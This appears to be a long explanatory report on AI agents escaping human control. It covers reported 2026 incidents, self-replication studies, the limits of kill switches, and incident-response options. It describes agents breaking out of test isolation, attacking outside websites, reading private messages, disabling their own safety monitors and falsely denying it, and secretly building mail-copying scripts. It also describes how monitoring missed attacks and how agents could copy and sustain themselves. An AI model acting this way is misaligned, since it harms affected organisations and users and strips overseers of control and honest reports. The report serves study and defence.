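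Google's Gemini agents attacked a real website in October during a test that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, was running. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* relays the two organisations' accounts second-hand. Trajectory Labs asked the agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test owned by the research institute Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents started probing Epoch AI's site for administrators' passwords and private records. Epoch AI noticed and gave them a dummy target and a way to write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages. When the researchers moved the test to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real site. Epoch AI could not independently confirm that the agents were running Gemini.

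Meta employees were using the company's assistant Muse, a working product. One of them discovered that Muse had been reading private messages in the encrypted app Signal when it reminded the employee to answer one, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

| Model's developer | Date | Systems reached | Delay before anyone noticed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
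| OpenAI | 8–13 July, with earlier escapes from May | Hugging Face's servers and private code | Hugging Face: about two days. OpenAI: nine days | Impossible tasks, persistent models, messages between agents |
| Anthropic | April onwards for the first three disclosed | A business, user accounts, computers that installed a package | At least three months from the earliest to its disclosure on 30 July | Tests connected to the internet by mistake |
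| Google (outside firm's test) | 20 October | Epoch AI's website | Epoch AI noticed during the attack | Impossible task, with orders never to stop |
| Meta | Reported in November | An employee's Signal messages | The employee noticed when Muse mentioned a message | Meta: "isolated incidents", some of them due to false output |

The failures in the table are quite different. OpenAI's agents broke out of isolation, while Anthropic's had an open connection and an instruction to attack something, so a configuration error was enough to put real organisations at risk. The OpenAI and Trajectory Labs cases are most alike in that both involved an impossible task. The Trajectory Labs researchers set theirs on purpose to see what would happen.

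### How common it is

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to measure such behaviour in late July. It ran agents 122 times with live internet access and with safeguards off. In 10 of those runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and that the models tended towards social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access). These counts aren't enough to rank the two models, because they don't show how many runs each model had and one bad run can contribute several actions.

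Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. That rate doesn't carry over to ordinary office use, because the institute chose the tasks and removed protections that ordinary customers have. Even for the same test, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4.5% and 14.5%. If ordinary safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, the reduction that OpenAI estimated for a different behaviour, it would be about one run in 1,200. A company that ran a million agent tasks a day would still have around 800 runs with unsanctioned actions each day, though most might be minor.

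Counts of real incidents have a different weakness, because they depend on how many incidents people report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The Hugging Face breach became public in the middle of those 30 days, and people look harder for incidents after a famous one, so the increase may partly reflect more reporting.

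### OpenAI's later disclosures

OpenAI published rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its agents on 16 September. AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them (CNA, *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the new rules. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two further incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

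Some of these cases preceded the Hugging Face breach. In June, agents used a German wiki to store information and leave messages. When its administrator began deleting the pages, one agent made a backup meant to survive the deletions (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). Agents also tried to get past protections on American government websites, including those of the Census Bureau, though OpenAI says the government data they obtained was public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, and expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data.

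OpenAI did get faster at noticing when agents reached outside systems. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring caught this after about 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. But staff did not stop the run until about two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI also discovered that it had misread some earlier alerts, because it had assumed that an agent had failed to get out whenever it did not find what it was looking for. Five days after the incident, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. California alleges that the pause lasted only five days.

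California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had told the public about 27 cases. No court has tested these allegations, and the total depends on what counts as losing control. That week, OpenAI named four outside organisations, including METR, that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

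On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a stranger case. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) recounts that an agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities during a training run on 17 October. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their record of the work with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This summary was accurate, but the agent then began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it could not find one, it wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address.

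Automatic monitoring found the scripts, which the agent never ran, and nobody was harmed. OpenAI suspects the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an agent will read. The case counts against explaining what happened in 2026 by impossible tasks, since a document about fitness is not hard to write.

### Loss of control, or badly secured tests?

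Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls these events "significant loss of control". He said in November that agents had escaped, broken into Hugging Face and then come back to take over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI's account differs slightly on the last step. The company confirms that agents gained administrator control of some of its systems, but says the activity there played no part in the Hugging Face attack and came partly from another model.

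Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and the security researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade instead see badly secured tests in which agents did what they had been rewarded for doing. A writer at TechRadar regretted calling the agents "rogue" because they "are doing exactly what they are designed to do". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

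They are right that nothing in the evidence requires a hostile motive. But OpenAI designed its training to produce agents that solve problems, and it got agents that also break into other companies' servers. Misprogramming is this difference between what agents are rewarded for and what they are designed to do. Another drawback of the word "rogue", the security technologist Bruce Schneier told the Daily Caller News Foundation, is that it can sound like an excuse. He compared it to a dog bite, for which the owner is responsible whether or not "the dog went rogue".

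Poor security in tests also can't explain every incident, because some happened outside tests. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes two ordinary coding jobs inside OpenAI in October. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI does not know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. In November the security company NewCore reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried and failed 31 times in five days to open apps on its employees' accounts, although one owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. NewCore sells protection against such agents, so it has a reason to publicise these attempts.

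Whether July's events were a loss of control depends partly on the definition. A United Nations scientific panel used the term in September 2026 for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The breach fits this definition because OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents between 8 and 20 July. Bengio and colleagues' definition from the same year also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI regained control within days of understanding the problem, though it had to rebuild some systems and halt research on one family of models. That was expensive but far from ruinous, so the breach does not meet the stricter definition.

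Of the four abilities that make up control, the ability to direct the agents failed first, because they pursued a score instead of demonstrating the skill that OpenAI wanted to measure. The ability to limit them failed next, and failed again after the repairs of early July. OpenAI could stop the agents throughout but did so late. Wiener's warning about operators who learn too late when to switch a machine off fits the days after 8 July quite well, but it fits 27 June less well because the staff had the information that day and misjudged it.

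Only some of what the agents did could be reversed. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but nobody could undo the copying of its private data. In at least 53 other cases, an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company admits that their consent did not cover moving the images. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that OpenAI is still trying to get the images removed from the third parties that now have them.

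## Can a running AI system be switched off?

An AI system stops once no computer is running its weights, so how easily it can be switched off depends largely on who owns those computers and whether the owners know what is running on them. OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because they ran on its own computers. Other systems run on a customer's machines, or on machines whose owners do not know the systems are there.

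### On the developer's servers

Customers of the largest commercial models usually don't receive the weights. If the developer stops responding to requests from the wholesaler's control program, the agent can't continue past its current step. The developer can cut off one customer or all of them, and a government can order it to do so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

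A powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. The developer can usually shut down the whole service within minutes through the software it controls that distributes work among those computers.

Deciding to switch off a system can take longer than switching it off. On 20 September, OpenAI's staff took hours to stop a training run after an alarm. Axios reports that under the company's new procedure, responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened.

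Nobody can stop an attack that monitoring misses. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in every run.

Switching off the model also leaves some of the agent's work running. The wholesaler's agent might have scheduled a payment for Friday, set up a rule that forwards certain emails, or left a small program on a rented server. These all continue without the model, so somebody has to find and cancel each one. The control program may also be set to switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. This is a sensible precaution against outages, but it would keep a faulty agent running.

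### In a customer's cloud

Some organisations run a model on computers they rent from a cloud company, often to keep their data private. The customer can shut those computers down within minutes, and the cloud company can suspend the customer's account just as quickly. The model's developer may be able to do little more than end the contract and stop supplying updates.

Shutting down one computer may not stop an AI system, because cloud software often starts a replacement automatically. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that engineers try hard to remove any single point of failure and plan for somebody cutting the power to some of their machines. This protects a system against accidents but also makes it harder to stop on purpose. The customer has to tell the software that manages the computers to shut the system down, then check that no backup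 copy starts elsewhere.

Another way to stop an agent is to take away its access. MuleSoft, which is owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that the agent needs for its task. MuleSoft claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An agent without credentials may keep running but can't pay anyone or send mail through the blocked accounts. The method covers only accounts the operator knows about, and OpenAI's agents created some of their own in July.

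### Downloaded as open weights

Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. Each person who runs one can stop it in seconds by closing the program, but cannot stop anyone else's. The developer can take the file off its website and ask other sites to do the same, which slows new downloads but does not affect existing copies. If 100,000 people have a copy and 99% of them delete it, 1,000 copies remain, and people can make another 100,000 from any one of them.

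The developer can't repair the remaining copies either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, notes that weaknesses in open models stay unpatched because the developer no longer hosts the models. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. A downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, so being unable to recall it matters most when people misuse it deliberately. Banks and email providers can still block what a particular copy does through their services.

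Open models may not stay far behind models that their developers can withdraw. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months in 2025. If the gap stays that size, a capability that only a few companies can switch off today could appear in an open model within a year.

### How size affects the search for copies

The amount of memory a model's weights (its learned numbers) take up determines which computers can run it. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,050 gigabytes. Holding the weights alone takes at least 14 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the calculations need extra memory. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the minimum to seven chips, but usually makes the model's output somewhat worse.

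A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Many useful models are larger. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one 80-gigabyte chip and a 122-billion-parameter one on two.

A large model is harder to copy unnoticed than a small one. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, a 1.05-terabyte model takes two hours and 20 minutes to copy, while a 4-gigabyte model takes 32 seconds. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, running the large model on 14 of them costs $672 a day. That many chips are usually found in data centres, whose owners have customer records and electricity bills. An investigator looking for the large model can therefore start with a fairly short list of companies. The small model could be on almost any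 modern computer, without causing unusual network traffic or electricity bills.

The largest models are the easiest to find and stop, which is fortunate because they are also the most capable. How long they remain the most capable depends on how quickly small models improve.

### Copied without permission

A thief might copy a model's weights, or an agent might copy them itself, and the developer then cannot turn off that copy. Whoever owns the computer it runs on still can, but first has to learn that it is there, and a cloud company may see only a paying customer. Finding one copy could take minutes or months, and the others keep running meanwhile. If every copy makes one new copy a day, defenders have to remove more than half of all copies each day to reduce the number.

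In 2024 METR described how agents might sustain themselves in this way, under the name "rogue replication". They would need to:

1. obtain a model's weights;
2. obtain compute to run them;
3. obtain money, or some other means of keeping the compute;
4. avoid removal by the people trying to shut them down.

Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto new machines. Its test, RepliBench, is a set of tasks in a closed environment, often with simulated banks and cloud companies. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and compute) than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

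If an agent has to complete four steps in a row, with a 60% chance at each, it completes all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so a 60% score on separate tasks doesn't mean a 60% chance of replicating. In practice, people would also be trying to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute argues that a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to. It judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

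Air and colleagues published a test of a longer part of the process in May 2026. They told models to break into a deliberately weak computer and install a working copy of a model on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or 81%. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in two of 36. Both had to install an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. A 27-billion-parameter model, which did copy its own weights, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. GPT-5.4 succeeded at the same rate, so the smaller model was not at a great disadvantage on this task.

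These rates leave out refusals, which matter for some models. The model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in nine of the 47 runs it didn't refuse, but it refused another 77, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter model a single instruction on a computer in Canada. Copies of it spread to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India in a total of two hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers ended the experiment. Nobody was defending these machines. The researchers had also supplied the weights and suitable chips, so the agents didn't need money. The study shows that models can now copy themselves, which they struggled to do in 2025, but it did not test the third and fourth of METR's conditions.

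In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR says the exercise did not provide robust accountability, because the companies could redact information and leave the project silently.

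The events of July fit both parts of that conclusion, since OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing but only days to shut most of them down. However, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the months after its assessment, which it tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is more cautious about the evidence. It rates the case for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it examined pointed in opposite directions. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't count against the later results. But Uuk and colleagues also point out that researchers can't responsibly run the most realistic test, which is to release a self-copying agent on the open internet and see whether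 it survives. Newer models won't remove that limit.

Companies have given replication less weight when deciding what to release. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists replication among the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI has moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### When switching it off does more harm

Sometimes people can stop a system but have good reasons not to. Suppose a hospital's AI system gets one drug order in 500 wrong. If the staff had to return to paper overnight, they might get one in 100 wrong. With 1,000 orders a day, switching the system off would raise daily errors from two to ten. The hospital would do better to keep the system on, have pharmacists check its orders, and prepare a replacement.

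The same reasoning could lead a hospital to keep a system running when it should stop it. A known error rate of one in 500 is a limited fault, but if the fault might grow or spread to other hospitals, stopping the system could be well worth it, even if that means ten errors a day. The hospital has to decide before it knows which kind of fault it has. Banks and power grid operators face the same difficulty, and more people depend on their decisions.

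People also disagree about whose losses count. *Can't we just unplug it?* asks who the "we" in its title is, since anyone whose work or comfort depends on a system has a reason to resist its removal. The developer of a faulty model might want to withdraw it while thousands of customers ask for more time. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* imagines a model spread across hospitals, banks and infrastructure that uses blackmail and sabotage to avoid being retired. That scenario requires a model that resists shutdown, but people's dependence on a model is an obstacle to shutting it down even if the model does nothing to protect itself.

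There are early signs of dependence on AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public connections between AI agents and financial tools, and found that between December 2024 and July 2025 a growing share of new connections let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data. During one outage of the companion service Character.AI, posts in its online forum rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and many people described symptoms of withdrawal. Forum members are probably more attached than the average user, so their posts are weak evidence of how common such feelings are.

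An organisation can stay able to switch off an AI system by practising working without it. Hospital staff who have recently spent a day working on paper will make fewer mistakes when they have to do so, and will know which services to restore first. These drills take time and money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so managers may be tempted to cut them.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

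In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the possibility of AI agents that nobody could remove. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that obey one controller. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage at length.

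Amodei's forecast is conditional on a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He did not say that such a swarm would exist or would attack. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported the same day that Amodei used the warning to argue that the industry should slow down. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that he gave few details of how such an attack would happen.

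In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, describes how an AI agent could reach a position where "they can't unplug you." The agent could arrange to run on hardware that its developer doesn't control, paid for by the agent itself or by somebody who doesn't know it is there. It could then spread by breaking into more computers or finding more money.

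If an AI agent spread to hardware its developer didn't control, the developer could no longer shut it down, but the hardware's owner still could. Whether the owner would do so depends on how well cloud companies know their customers and how quickly they react to a warning. The agent would also have to find new hosts faster than it lost old ones.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that a takeover was unlikely any time soon, because today's most capable models need massive data centres and few places could host them. The arithmetic supports this for a model that needs 14 chips. He also said that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic with evidence that models could replicate on other systems. Air and colleagues had already provided some evidence of this in their experiment, with a model that needs one chip.

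Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, points out that an ordinary botnet runs on other people's devices almost for free, while a swarm of agents needs models and compute. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the developer can notice and cut it off, and if it uses an open one, somebody has to pay for the chips. Lee told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". That control would be weaker if agents could steal computing time on a large scale, which is why the security of data centres matters so much.

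Other sceptics object to the phrase "the entire internet". Numa Dhamani of iVerify pointed out that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and asked what taking it over would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, however, argued that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024 supports his point. All three work for companies that sell security products, so their commercial interests don't explain why they disagree.

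Amodei's claim about damage is therefore easier to defend than his claim about the entire internet. A botnet could cause enormous losses while most of the internet kept working. Whether the agents are "persistent" matters more than whether they reach the entire internet, because the damage depends heavily on how long they survive once people start removing them.

Researchers could test that in a closed network with realistic defences, a team trying to remove the agents, and no free chips. If each copy produced more than one further copy before the team removed it, the swarm would grow, and Amodei's worry would look much better founded. If the copies died out in repeated trials, even with more capable models, the sceptics would have the better case. Researchers could also look for the smallest model that can complete the whole cycle, because its size determines how many computers could host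 it. Cloud companies could measure how fast they react by staging drills in which a tester rents chips under a false identity and staff have to find and suspend the account.

METR's next assessment, at the end of 2026, could provide evidence sooner. In March 2026, the agents it studied could not keep a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. If the next assessment finds that agents can, that would support Amodei's timetable. Waiting until September 2027 would settle less, because Amodei forecast only what a swarm could do. If no such botnet had appeared by then, he might have been wrong, or developers might have improved their safeguards in time.

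## What could be done if an AI system were out of control on the internet?

Suppose copies of an AI agent are running on thousands of computers in several countries. Nobody can recall them, and they break into more machines every day. No government has had to deal with this, but security teams have a standard sequence for ordinary break-ins. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University applies much the same sequence to AI: detect the problem, verify it, contain it, remove it, and recover. Containment stops the system from spreading and acting, and removal makes sure it can't start again. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification largely to others, although OpenAI's response in the summer of 2026 went wrong at those steps.

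### Detection

The developer can usually observe a misbehaving model best, but may not be the first to notice an attack, as in the Hugging Face breach. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and people can modify and run open-weight models without being monitored. The researchers also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

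Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on the signs that would reveal it. They also recommend that governments track compute, consider requiring companies to report incidents, and protect employees who speak up. They advise developers to write procedures for escalating alarms and to practise them regularly. The alarm that OpenAI's staff misjudged on 27 June 2026 supports that last recommendation.

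Someone also has to piece together warnings from different places. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had only part of the evidence for days. The official who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025 has proposed a council to work out the most dangerous plausible explanation of such warnings and what to do if it were true (Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*). The council would need no new agency or law, but it would depend on companies sharing embarrassing information quickly.

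Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale for such warnings in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The scale has five warning levels above a baseline and is modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
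| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different deployments; two or more signs together; signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

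The scale uses seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and gradually losing safe behaviour during deployment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the level in February 2026.

The incidents since then fit Level 3 best. Agents exceeded their permissions in products in use and in ordinary office work at several companies, as well as in tests. The Hugging Face breach also meets some of the conditions for Level 4. Its agents did measurable harm and showed three signs in one case: they acquired resources without permission, faked records and pursued a score instead of the intended task.

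Ritika Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. OpenAI could regain control, though it could not undo everything its agents had done. The worst incidents also happened during testing and training, so they don't amount to widespread incidents in real use.

Under Level 1, a sign that appears only in a test counts as a mild warning, but the Hugging Face breach began in a test. A test that can reach the internet should count as real use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) avoids this problem by grading events by severity and persistence, wherever they begin.

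### Verification

Before acting, a government would want to know who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials that advises the president.

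The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

In the first half, the participants could not settle who was attacking, and most of their other decisions depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they would consider the attack an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI system, they would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

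Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications. But participants didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate shutting them down. In two of the runs, they also discussed what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

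Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI system might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about the real world because the scenario dictated how far the agents had spread, and because most participants were analysts. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials.

The exercise doesn't show how long it would take to identify an attacker, because the organisers supplied the answer after a week. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents' attack in July, and an agent running on stolen hardware might take longer to identify. Participants in all four runs wanted a private channel to China for such a crisis, and Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced one for AI incidents.

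### Containment

Gruetzemacher starts from Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only option is to make the situation recoverable beforehand. For example, engineers could give power stations manual shutdown controls that no software can override. If control can be regained, people need a plan, and the right one depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

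Loss of control is accidental when it comes from how AI systems interact or from people's dependence on them, and adversarial when an AI system deliberately works against human control.

Separating the parts of a system that are driving one another often stops a fast accident. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly, electricity grids disconnect sections when their frequency becomes abnormal, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. These circuit breakers act automatically, before anyone understands the cause, and people can reset them afterwards. A breaker for AI agents might cut their network connection when they exceed a set number of actions per minute. Gruetzemacher wants breakers to disconnect the system if the breakers fail.

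An adversary could learn the limit that trips the breaker and stay just below it, or wait for the breaker to reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends planned escalation, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Authorities would first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure. Each step would need approval from a higher level of government and would stay in force until checks confirmed that the threat was gone.

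He divides the measures into three classes by severity:

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: planned escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: local measures, up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, limits on compute | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, a coordinated international response |
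| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measures would. If a measure does damage C whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents damage D if it is real, then using it reduces damage on average only when the chance of a real alarm is above C/D. Pausing one data centre might cost $1 million and prevent $100 million in damage, so it would be justified if that chance were above 1%. A national power cut that did half as much harm as the disaster it prevented would need a chance above 50%. Automatic breakers therefore suit Class 0 much better than Class 2, where a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

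Data-centre owners, cloud companies and network operators would do most of the work of containing the system, whether or not a government had the legal authority to order it. Containment could fail if the agents had moved to home computers, which these companies don't control, or if one country refused to act. Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that some international bodies already have crisis procedures they could use without a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its arrangements to financial shocks involving AI.

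Gruetzemacher also counts gradual over-dependence on AI as accidental, which is close to what Martin Rees fears. Circuit breakers would be little help there, because nothing happens suddenly enough to trip them, and disconnecting the systems could cause the breakdown people wanted to avoid.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three responses to a rogue AI system that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The United States could conceivably carry out each of them alone and at short notice.

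The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space would send a burst of energy towards the ground, causing voltage surges that can destroy electronics. But buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts it to about a tenth. Data centres might therefore survive while power lines failed. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the attack might disable the computers and power supplies that people needed to fight the AI system.

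Shutting down the global internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** The large companies that carry traffic between networks could stop announcing routes. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically undo the change.
- **The address book.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine have headquarters in the United States. Without those servers, most look-ups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
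- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Over 1,000 exchange points exist, along with satellites and private networks, so some traffic would find another way.

Any of these measures would also disrupt banking, public safety and the control of essential infrastructure. People would then have to organise the AI system's removal without the internet. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper for RAND, argues that even a partial shutdown could disrupt the AI system, though the system would probably keep spreading.

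The third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing time the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system's copies and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to find computing power wherever it could. But the hunter/killer would need enough freedom to beat an unconstrained opponent, and people might then lose control of it as well. Neither tool exists, and either could damage the computers it entered.

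Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two, but he considers none of the three reliable. He concludes that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. His pessimism applies to a very demanding case, because he excludes local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. Those measures might be enough if people noticed the system early.

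### Removal

Containment can leave many copies of an AI system intact but unable to act. Suppose a network shutdown eliminates 99.9% of 100,000 copies. If every copy makes one new copy a day after the network returns, the remaining 100 will grow to more than 100,000 in ten days. The authorities would then have to decide again whether to shut down the network, and the first shutdown may already have done enormous damage.

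OpenAI made this mistake on a small scale in July 2026, when it resumed testing after repairing only the flaws it knew about. The agents didn't need a hostile motive to get around the repairs. This suggests that responders should choose between the two columns of Gruetzemacher's table based on what a system does rather than its presumed motives.

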